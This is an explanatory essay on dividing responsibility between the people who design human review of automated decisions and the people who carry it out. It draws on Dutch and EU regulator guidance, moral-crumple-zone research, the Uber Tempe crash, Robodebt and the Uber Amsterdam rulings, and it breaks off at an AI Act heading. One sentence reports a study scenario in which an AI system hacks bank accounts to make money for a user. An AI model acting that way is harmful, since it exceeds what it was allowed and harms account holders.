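# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions: Dividing Responsibility Between Those Who Design It and Those Who Carry It Out

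## Automated decisions, human review and the two roles

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone makes by adopting the software's output. Lenders use such software to judge credit applications, employers to sort job candidates, and public bodies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The word "algorithm" covers both software that follows rules people wrote beforehand, such as refusing applicants who earn less than a set amount, and software that uses machine learning, in which a computer derives the link between input and output from data. With machine learning, the people who use the result often cannot say exactly how it came about.

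The second half of that definition needs some defence, because organisations may easily overlook that a decision can remain automated after an employee signs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that a signature ends the automation among several flawed assumptions in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that a process is in effect automated if an employee accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS does not call every advisory tool an automated decision system, but it wants organisations to treat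 a tool as one wherever staff rely on it heavily.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, and expertise does not reliably protect against it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

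### Why organisations add a human check

Human intervention means that a person reviews an automated output and has the power to change the result. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), says in its press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that this is meant to ensure that someone makes the decision carefully and to prevent an algorithm from unintentionally excluding or discriminating against people.

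Algorithms reflect general patterns, while a human reviewer can consider the circumstances of a single case. The AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, gives the example of a warehouse employee whom an algorithm flags as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A human reviewer may quickly notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. Other examples in the guide include a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud, and an address field that is empty because the person has a protected address.

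Organisations also have a legal motive to put a person into the process, whether or not that person contributes anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside that restriction. European regulators anticipated this motive, and the AP quotes their guidelines: "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, such as the warehouse company in the example.

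The people affected are poorly placed to notice a sham review. Nearly two in five respondents to a Dutch survey did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that human review works.

Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee a better decision either. Reviewers have their own biases, and some distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are, a tendency known as algorithmic aversion. The EDPS describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues on hiring and lending decisions, involving 1,400 professionals and two AI systems, only one of which aimed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.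 In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS warns that a system is poorly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and that the organisation should not use it until it has dealt with the risks.

### What makes a check meaningful

Human intervention is meaningful when it can really influence the decision. The European guidelines call intervention that cannot do so a "token gesture". In an explanatory note to the Dutch tax authority, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (August 2025), the AP wrote that a human's assessment, instead of the computer's, has to determine the consequences.

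The AP explains that this requires the employee to have all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the person concerned can add, and room to weigh individual circumstances. The employee must also be competent, which takes training and at least a rough understanding of how the tool arrives at its results. The employee must be able to overrule the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. Time pressure or a confusing system can interfere with all this, and the decision may then still count as solely automated.

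Having a person involved in a decision does little to show that human oversight is meaningful. The tax authority was using more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention, the oldest of them from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and for a small number it did not know. The AP told the tax authority to find out whether the intervention was also meaningful. In Britain, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. They often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026).

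The EDPS uses "meaningful" a little differently, to describe oversight in which a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. By this definition, a reviewer who changes many results for the worse influences the outcome but does not provide meaningful oversight. The AP's definition is more useful for dividing duties, because an organisation can check beforehand whether a reviewer has the information, skill, time and power to change a result, but can only tell later whether the decisions have improved.

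A reviewer overrides the software by rejecting or changing its output. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without considering them. A reviewer who never overrides the software is not necessarily rubber-stamping, since they may have studied each case properly and been right to accept the output.

### Designers and assessors

Whether a check is meaningful depends on two groups of people, and the AP wrote its guide for both. In the guide, "designers" are those within an organisation "who design and implement human intervention", and "assessors" are those who carry it out. Other authors call the assessors reviewers, operators or overseers.

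In the warehouse, the assessor is the supervisor who spots the dentist's appointment. The designers are the people who made sure the supervisor would see the flag before it had any effect, have the employee's calendar at hand, and be able to cancel the flag. In another of the AP's examples, the designers failed. A monitoring algorithm emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but was never told how to change anything in the system, so the manager's correct assessment doesn't affect the result.

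In human intervention, a "designer" may be an operations manager who sets daily targets, a lawyer who writes the review procedure, or a data protection officer who advises on it. A data scientist is also a designer to the extent that their choices shape the review, for instance by deciding whether a risk score appears on the screen with reasons or as a bare number. The word can be confusing because it suggests the people who build the software, and the AP itself uses it that way once, in an example about an insurer's algorithm. Because the label describes what someone does, one person can be both a designer and an assessor. The AP recommends involving assessors in the design, since managers and developers may be further from the work and lack the expertise.

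The guide's four chapters cover the human, technology and design, process, and governance, and nearly all of them end in lists of questions. These include how many cases an assessor handles in a day, what the screen shows and in what order, and whether the assessor can correct wrong data. An individual assessor can answer such questions but can rarely change the answers. Assessors also rarely decide whether the organisation uses seeded test cases, which contain a known error and show whether assessors catch it. Nor do they usually decide what goes into the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the analysis of risks to people that the law requires before high-risk processing. Most of what makes an assessor's work meaningful is therefore decided before the assessor starts reviewing cases.

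### The Dutch guidance and what it leaves open

The AP opened a public consultation on 6 March 2025 with its notice *Consultation meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision making* (2025). By 6 April it had received responses from government bodies, foundations, companies, trade associations and academics. It summarised them in the five-page *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which is dated May and was published on 3 June according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025). The final guidance followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The Dutch government noted in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) that there is also an English version.

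The definitions of designer and assessor quoted above, and the examples, come from the consultation text of March 2025. The two words may not be fixed terms in Dutch regulation. Digital Policy Alert's short summary of the final guidance mentions assessors but not designers, and the AP's note to the tax authority, which cites the final guidance, refers to an employee. The distinction is useful whatever terms the AP has settled on.

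The guidance is not law, but it shows how a regulator with enforcement powers interprets the law. The AP presented the consultation text as a tool and expressly not as a checklist, and several respondents asked what its legal status would be. Within weeks of publishing the final version, the AP cited it when asking the tax authority for a plan to review every selection tool in use.

According to the consultation text, the organisation must retain responsibility for its use of an algorithm, which "should not lie with the assessor alone". The AP draws on the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner, who warned that people can blame assessors for harm caused by the choice to deploy an algorithm or by its poor design. Human intervention then acts as a "band-aid" on an already broken process. For the same reason, the AP does not want controllers to make assessors oversee the whole process, even though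 assessors are closest to the decisions and may be the first to notice, for example, that the algorithm flags people with a certain level of education too often.

The text is much vaguer about who inside the organisation should answer for what. Its chapter on governance opens with the question of how ultimate responsibility can remain "with the right persons", but never identifies them. The text has no separate lists of duties for designers and assessors. The AP writes that an organisation should not punish an assessor for making a mistake, and then that assessors should not be free of consequences for incorrect decisions. Both statements are reasonable, but someone writing a staff policy would need to know when each one applies.

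Several respondents noticed the gap and asked how an organisation can prevent responsibility for the entire process from ending up with the assessor. Others warned that errors often stem from broader choices, and that an assessor's involvement can lend a system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They thought a more explicit division of roles could help. One respondent wanted larger organisations to appoint a senior person to take responsibility for the process. The EDPS has since put a documented framework of "roles, responsibilities, and escalation procedures" at the top of its checklist, though it too leaves each organisation to decide who holds each role.

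### Responsibility, accountability and liability at a lender

A hypothetical lender uses a model that recommends refusing 300 loan applications a day. The lender does not want to refuse anyone based on the model's recommendation alone, so it employs ten assessors, who each have six hours a day to review the recommended refusals. An assessor can confirm a refusal or override it. The designers are the people at the lender who set the number of assessors and their review hours, chose what the assessors see on their screens, and wrote the override procedure. The lender is the controller. If the lender bought the model, then under the EU's AI Act the firm that developed and sold it would be the provider, and the lender would be the deployer.

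Responsibility is the duty to do a task. Each assessor at the lender has a responsibility to consider the application before confirming a refusal, and the designers have a responsibility to make that possible.

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what happened. If assessors are found to have confirmed refusals for months without reading them, the accountable owner should explain to the board and the regulator how the lender let this happen. The accountable owner is a named senior person who answers for the whole process, including both design and assessment.

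Liability is the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm. If a court orders the lender to compensate an applicant for an unlawful refusal, the lender is liable, no matter which employee made the mistake.

People often use the first two words interchangeably, and what the AP calls ultimate responsibility is closer to accountability in this sense. The difference has practical effects. The AP noted that the Dutch tax authority could not show, for many of its older selection tools, that anyone had examined the risk of discrimination beforehand, because the documents were missing. Somebody may well have done that work, but without a record the tax authority could not answer for it, and under the GDPR an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

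## How responsibility gets lost between designers and assessors

Suppose the company supplying the lender with applicants' bank data changes its file format, and the figures the model uses no longer include income from second jobs. The model starts recommending refusal for people who could afford their loans. The assessors see the reason "insufficient income" beside a figure that looks ordinary, and they confirm most of the refusals. Three months later an applicant complains, and the lender finds several hundred similar cases.

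Responsibility for this error can get lost in three ways. Managers may blame the assessors, whose names are on the refusals. The assessors may answer that they treated the income figure as settled because it came from the system, and looked only at the rest of the file. And it may turn out that nobody had the task of noticing the new file format.

### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

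Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, asking whether the person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He held that officials do not escape responsibility merely because others also contributed, or because someone else would have done the same in their place. He rejected the common approach of holding whoever is highest in the chain of authority responsible, because that person may not have known of the error or been able to prevent it. He also rejected holding the group responsible as a whole, because that ignores how much the members' contributions differed.

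At the lender, an assessor who ignored an applicant's payslips when they were on screen would be partly responsible. If the assessor had no access to payslips, they would have a good excuse, and the designer who withheld that access would have to justify the decision. Thompson's argument shows that shared causation does not excuse everyone involved, but it gives an organisation no way to find out afterwards who did what. The argument is also about moral blame, whereas an accountable owner has to explain an error to the regulator whether or not they were personally at fault. Thompson's objection to blaming the person at the top therefore does not rule out having such an owner.

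In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. It is one of the four barriers to accountability she identified, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish lists in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The second is that people tend to regard bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. The third is that people blame the computer and stop looking for a responsible person. The fourth is that companies own software and profit from it but refuse liability for what it does.

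Nissenbaum's example of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had taken part in its development that it was hard to see what any key individual had done. Her account helps explain how the people who make a system avoid answering for it, but it is less useful for predicting who gets the blame instead.

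### Blame moves down to the assessor

Elish argues that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Responsibility gets lost in several steps. An organisation gives most of the control to an automated system and keeps a person to monitor it and step in. The rules give that person final authority. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Then something goes wrong while the system is working as its makers specified, so no component counts as faulty. The operator was the last to act, and the first accounts of the accident describe what the operator did. Details of the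 design emerge later, and fewer people hear about them.

Elish finds this pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the reading they relied on instead was wrong. Headlines blamed human error, and one news agency story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier disasters, describes the same pattern in a hospital. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, people blame the nurse who should have caught the error.

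The lender's case log records which assessor confirmed each refusal and when, but not who decided that assessors would see a total income figure without its sources. A manager who investigates using only the log will be able to identify the assessors but not whoever made that design decision.

Elish says that moral crumple zones do not appear in every automated system. Her counterexample is again the Therac-25, where the press blamed a computer error and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her article deals with perceptions of blame, particularly in America, rather than legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how common the pattern is.

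### The Uber test car in Tempe

One of Elish's cases was still unresolved when she wrote about it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had designed the driving system and the arrangements for supervising it. The assessor was an operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

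The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. It also could not anticipate people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had encountered such pedestrians.

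The system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber relied on the operator instead. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

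According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and weak state oversight. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB concluded that this had made the remaining operator's job harder and removed a safeguard. Uber could have checked recordings to see whether its operators were paying attention, but rarely did.

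The NTSB does not assign blame, and the legal system treated Uber and the operator very differently. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with the woman's relatives soon after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's tests. Uber later sold its self-driving unit.

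Criminal blame therefore fell on the operator alone, much as Elish had feared. The case is a weaker example of someone being blamed for events beyond their control, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a system usually works. Uber could have expected its operators to become inattentive, and it had removed the second person who might have noticed.

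### Judgement moves up to the design

A loan assessor has minutes rather than seconds to decide, but can still stop exercising judgement, and this is harder to notice. The designers choose the data and the cut-off for refusing a loan. The assessor assumes that people with more expertise have already settled whether the applicant's income is high enough, and only looks for something obviously odd. The designers may accept a crude cut-off because they expect assessors to correct its mistakes. When both happen, nobody considers whether this particular applicant can repay the loan.

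In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner called the result "quasi-automation", meaning that an organisation includes people as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise automated process. His examples were self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Wagner argued that the law tends to regulate either human decisions or machine decisions. A person who rubber-stamps decisions can therefore take a process outside the rules for automated decisions without adding real control.

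The EDPS uses Wagner's term more loosely, for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendation. That would cover nearly every assessor, including one who studies each file and rightly agrees with the system, so Wagner's narrower meaning is more useful for judging an oversight arrangement. Wagner identifies a loophole and a reason to exploit it, but does not measure how often reviewers rubber-stamp recommendations. In Europe, the rule against fabricated human involvement closes at least part of the loophole if someone enforces it.

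*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how an overseer's sense of responsibility changes when the design leaves little to decide. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six possible actions, but for some participants a support system had disabled some of these as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

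Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so designers can apparently remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. Faas and colleagues also found that participants with one action made the best decisions, because the support system always left a correct action available until the final emergency. A design that takes over the judgement may therefore improve results as long as the design is right. The participants were not professional overseers and no real drone was at risk, so the experiment is better evidence of how a restricted choice feels than of how hard people check in a real job.

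The way an organisation presents its software can have a similar effect. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment by the Boston Consulting Group in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers told each participant that the document was the work of a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Participants who thought an AI employee had written it found fewer of the errors, felt less accountable for mistakes and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the document. The lender would be unwise to give the model a name and a job title.

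Assessors can also have good personal reasons to defer to the system. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. An assessor can cite the system's output as an excuse for accepting a wrong recommendation, but has no such excuse for rejecting a correct one.

### Profiling jobseekers in Poland

Staff in Polish employment offices worked under this kind of pressure. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive, and those in the third were eligible for very little. The labour ministry designed the system. Counsellors in local offices interviewed each jobseeker, entered the answers and could change the profile that the software calculated.

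Counsellors changed the software's profile in 0.58% of cases. That figure alone does not prove rubber-stamping, and because counsellors entered the answers themselves, some could have influenced the profile before it appeared. But a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check corrections, so they could expect questions for changing a profile but not for accepting a wrong one. The low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the software was accurate.

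Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis in 2018 because the government had used a regulation, rather than a statute, to specify which data to collect. The system ended the following year. The ministry had involved a counsellor in every decision, with formal power to correct it, but the ruling did not settle whether the counsellors' reviews had been meaningful or who should be held responsible when people received the wrong profile.

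The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on the Polish counsellors to support its view that a person can protect people from machine errors and digital rigidity. This protection depends on what happens to staff who override the machine. A lender that investigates overrides should also investigate a sample of confirmations, so that agreeing with the model is not the safer choice for staff.

### Tasks that belong to nobody

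The change in the lender's bank data exposes a different weakness. The designers tested the model before launch and then moved to other projects. The data supplier announced its new format in an email to a technician, who made sure the files still loaded. Each assessor handled about 30 of the 300 daily cases and could not tell from an individual file that the data was leaving out all second incomes. Although everyone did their own job, no one was responsible for comparing this month's refusals with last month's or for deciding when to stop using the model.

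People who share a check may make less effort because they count on one another. A check can also be missed because no one was assigned to do it. This tends to happen when something changes after launch, because organisations usually assign tasks based on what the process needs on its first day.

People may fail to notice the gaps because they assume that others have more control. AlgoSoc's *Designing a 'fair' human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a workshop in Eindhoven in July 2025 where experts played developers, users or people subject to a decision system, using real cases from health care and welfare. Each group thought it had little control and assumed that the others had more control and more information, although all had received the same handouts. Even the developers saw no way to stop the system. A role-playing exercise is only an illustration, but a designer and an assessor at the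 lender could easily hold the same mistaken belief about each other.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a missing check affected hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015, the government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services built and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying policy.

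Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered whole years, so the scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year and claimed benefits during the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The scheme would then calculate a debt for the months in which that person had earned nothing.

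Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined such discrepancies by hand. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not respond, the debt could stand without any officer having considered the case. The scheme thus shifted much of the assessor's work to the people under suspicion. Some frontline staff warned that the debts were wrong, but managers did not act.

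A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income to calculate debts was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet nonetheless indicated that no new legislation was needed. The scheme ran for more than four years before the government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for debts.

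The Commission concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services had known that the cabinet proposal was misleading and had stayed silent, so unclear responsibility between the two departments only partly explains the failure. A missing check and deliberate silence can look the same from outside, since in both cases nobody raises the problem. A written record of who had to confirm the scheme's legality would have made it much easier to tell the two apart.

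The state bore most of the consequences. It refunded more than 700 million dollars, agreed to pay 112 million in compensation in a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further 475 million. Those for individuals came more slowly. The Commission referred some people to other authorities in a sealed chapter of its report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

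### Do assessors really take most of the blame?

Robodebt does not fit the idea of the moral crumple zone. The official findings were against department heads and ministers, and the government paid. In Tempe, only the operator was convicted. The type of proceeding may partly explain the difference. A criminal court needs a defendant whose own conduct broke the law, and in a car crash that is easiest to show for the person at the wheel. A Royal Commission can demand years of internal documents and trace a decision to its origin. Robodebt also had few assessors to blame, because the scheme had removed most of them.

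Experiments allow a more controlled comparison, although they measure people's opinions about invented cases. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI system wrongly classified the patient as low priority. They then judged the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. They blamed the nurse about as much when she only monitored the system as when she had to approve each decision, and much less when the system ran without her.

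The second experiment also varied the quality of the design. In the flawed version, the system did not respond to the considerations that mattered, and no one properly understood its abilities and limits. Participants then blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. This contradicts part of Elish's metaphor, since the nurse did not take the blame for the designers. It also suggests that assessors cannot rely on evidence of bad design to excuse them.

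In an experiment on accidents involving people and autonomous machines, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, so blame does not always add up across parties. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. When the story also mentioned the system's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause.

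These results may differ because blame depends on whether people think of the designers. The hospital stories always mentioned the IT staff and the board, so participants had them in mind from the start. If this explanation is right, an incident report that names only the assessor will increase the blame on the assessor, even if every statement in it is true. Elish made a similar point about early news coverage.

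The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study of 164 people, who usually blamed a robot for a workplace accident if the human had only been monitoring it. But a robot cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a regulator, so someone else has to answer for its share of the blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign fault they first gave to an AI system. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% gave some of the fault to the system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked for a new division.

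Three participants had started from the same figures: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the system. One moved the whole 15% to the company. Another spread it across the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Many of these participants had scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgements the victim or the user received more blame than this scaling would have given them. The users in these stories gave the AI system instructions rather than reviewing its decisions as employees, so the figures do not carry over directly to loan assessors. They do show that people who blame the software will not automatically transfer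 that blame to the organisation behind it. They may also place part of it on a rejected applicant, perhaps for not having mentioned a second job.

Employers generally have to pay for an employee's mistake, even when the employee takes the blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, making the employer responsible for 64%. Under state law, a victim can claim the full damages from a single defendant whose share is above 60%. Assessors instead risk discipline, dismissal and, in rare cases such as Tempe, prosecution. The people who designed the process may face no consequences, even when their organisation pays in full.

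Assessors may take on blame that they could refuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about errors in bank lending, such as discrimination against qualified applicants. The scenarios did not specify which of two teammates had caused the error. Participants assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when the teammate was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that human.

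Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy, since participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions and thought the human could have chosen differently. The studies compared human and AI teammates, so they do not show how responsibility would be divided between assessors and the managers who designed their work. But if the lender's assessors apologise for refusals caused by a faulty data feed, the apology is poor evidence that they were at fault. The lender still has to find out what they could see.

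## What the law assigns and what it leaves to the organisation

If the wrongly refused applicants sue or complain to a regulator, the case will be against the lender. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act place nearly all their duties on organisations. Assessors appear in these laws mainly as people the organisation must select, train and equip.

### The controller's duties under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR lists the principles for handling personal data, including fairness and accuracy. Under Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for following them and must be able to show that it does. Article 24 requires the controller to take technical and organisational measures to do so, and to update them when necessary. The missing second incomes are an accuracy problem, and the lender is responsible for it whether the mistake came from the data feed or from an assessor.

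The duty to show compliance can decide a case. In Dutch civil proceedings, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law blog hosted by Leiden University, compare that rule with Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR and discuss whether the GDPR partly reverses the burden of proof. A month later, the Court of Justice of the EU partly answered that question in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. It ruled that when someone claims damages, the controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. Because the court relied on Article 5(2), the same reasoning may well apply to a lender that relies on human review.

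Article 22 of the GDPR covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, as the law firm Covington explains in *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025). The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The controller may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

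*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), distinguishes two legal roles for human review in the UK. Review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can also be a task that data protection law requires. A loan assessor who studies the file before a refusal takes the decision out of Article 22. A colleague who reconsiders a refusal after the applicant objects provides a safeguard for a decision that software has already made. The lender needs to know which of these jobs it has given its staff, because even a good appeals process does not make the original refusals any less automated.

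The controller must also carry out the data protection impact assessment, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one. Article 35 requires this when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. The requirement is not limited to solely automated decisions, so a lender cannot avoid the assessment by hiring assessors. Under European guidelines, the controller should also record in the assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. The lender therefore has to describe the assessors' role before it refuses its first applicant, so this task falls to the designers.

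Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a controller could rely on automation alone even if a human could have made the same decision. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text that member states are discussing appears to no longer include the change.

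### Symbolic review at Uber

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process Uber relied on. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision, following internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

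Uber had won in the Amsterdam District Court, which accepted its explanation that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The court found this to be meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

The Court of Appeal examined what Uber's employees had contributed to each decision. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding. The court found that Uber had breached Article 22 because it had not shown that the reviews were much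 more than a "purely symbolic act". The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

Uber described the same procedure for all four drivers, so the cases differed in what it could show about each one. The court did not establish that the employees had failed to read the files, and they may have studied them carefully without recording it. The interview is not conclusive evidence either, since a reviewer can listen to someone and still follow the software. But the ruling gives the lender good reason not to rely on a written procedure and a second signature. The lender needs records of what an assessor considered in a particular case, and of cases in which assessors changed the result.

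*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that, in two related rulings on the same day, the court also treated several other processes at Uber and the rival platform Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. The court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about how the decisions worked. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain its decisions to two of the drivers, and imposed penalties that the drivers' union, ADCU, put at €584,000 (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*).

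A much larger sanction followed on 21 August 2026, when the Dutch authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, and when it blocked or removed them for low ratings. The AP therefore did not have to decide whether a review was symbolic. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

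Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The appeal may depend partly on timing. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that no person assessed the case when the driver lost access to work. A later review can restore an account, but the initial block would still be an automated decision. The lender would face the same problem if its software sent out refusals overnight and assessors looked at them in the morning.

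The Amsterdam ruling remains a more useful guide to token review than the fine, and no later court decision appears to have replaced it. But it comes from one national appeal court and rests on the evidence that one company offered. The Court of Justice has so far addressed a different aspect of Article 22, holding in its 2023 Schufa judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

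### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

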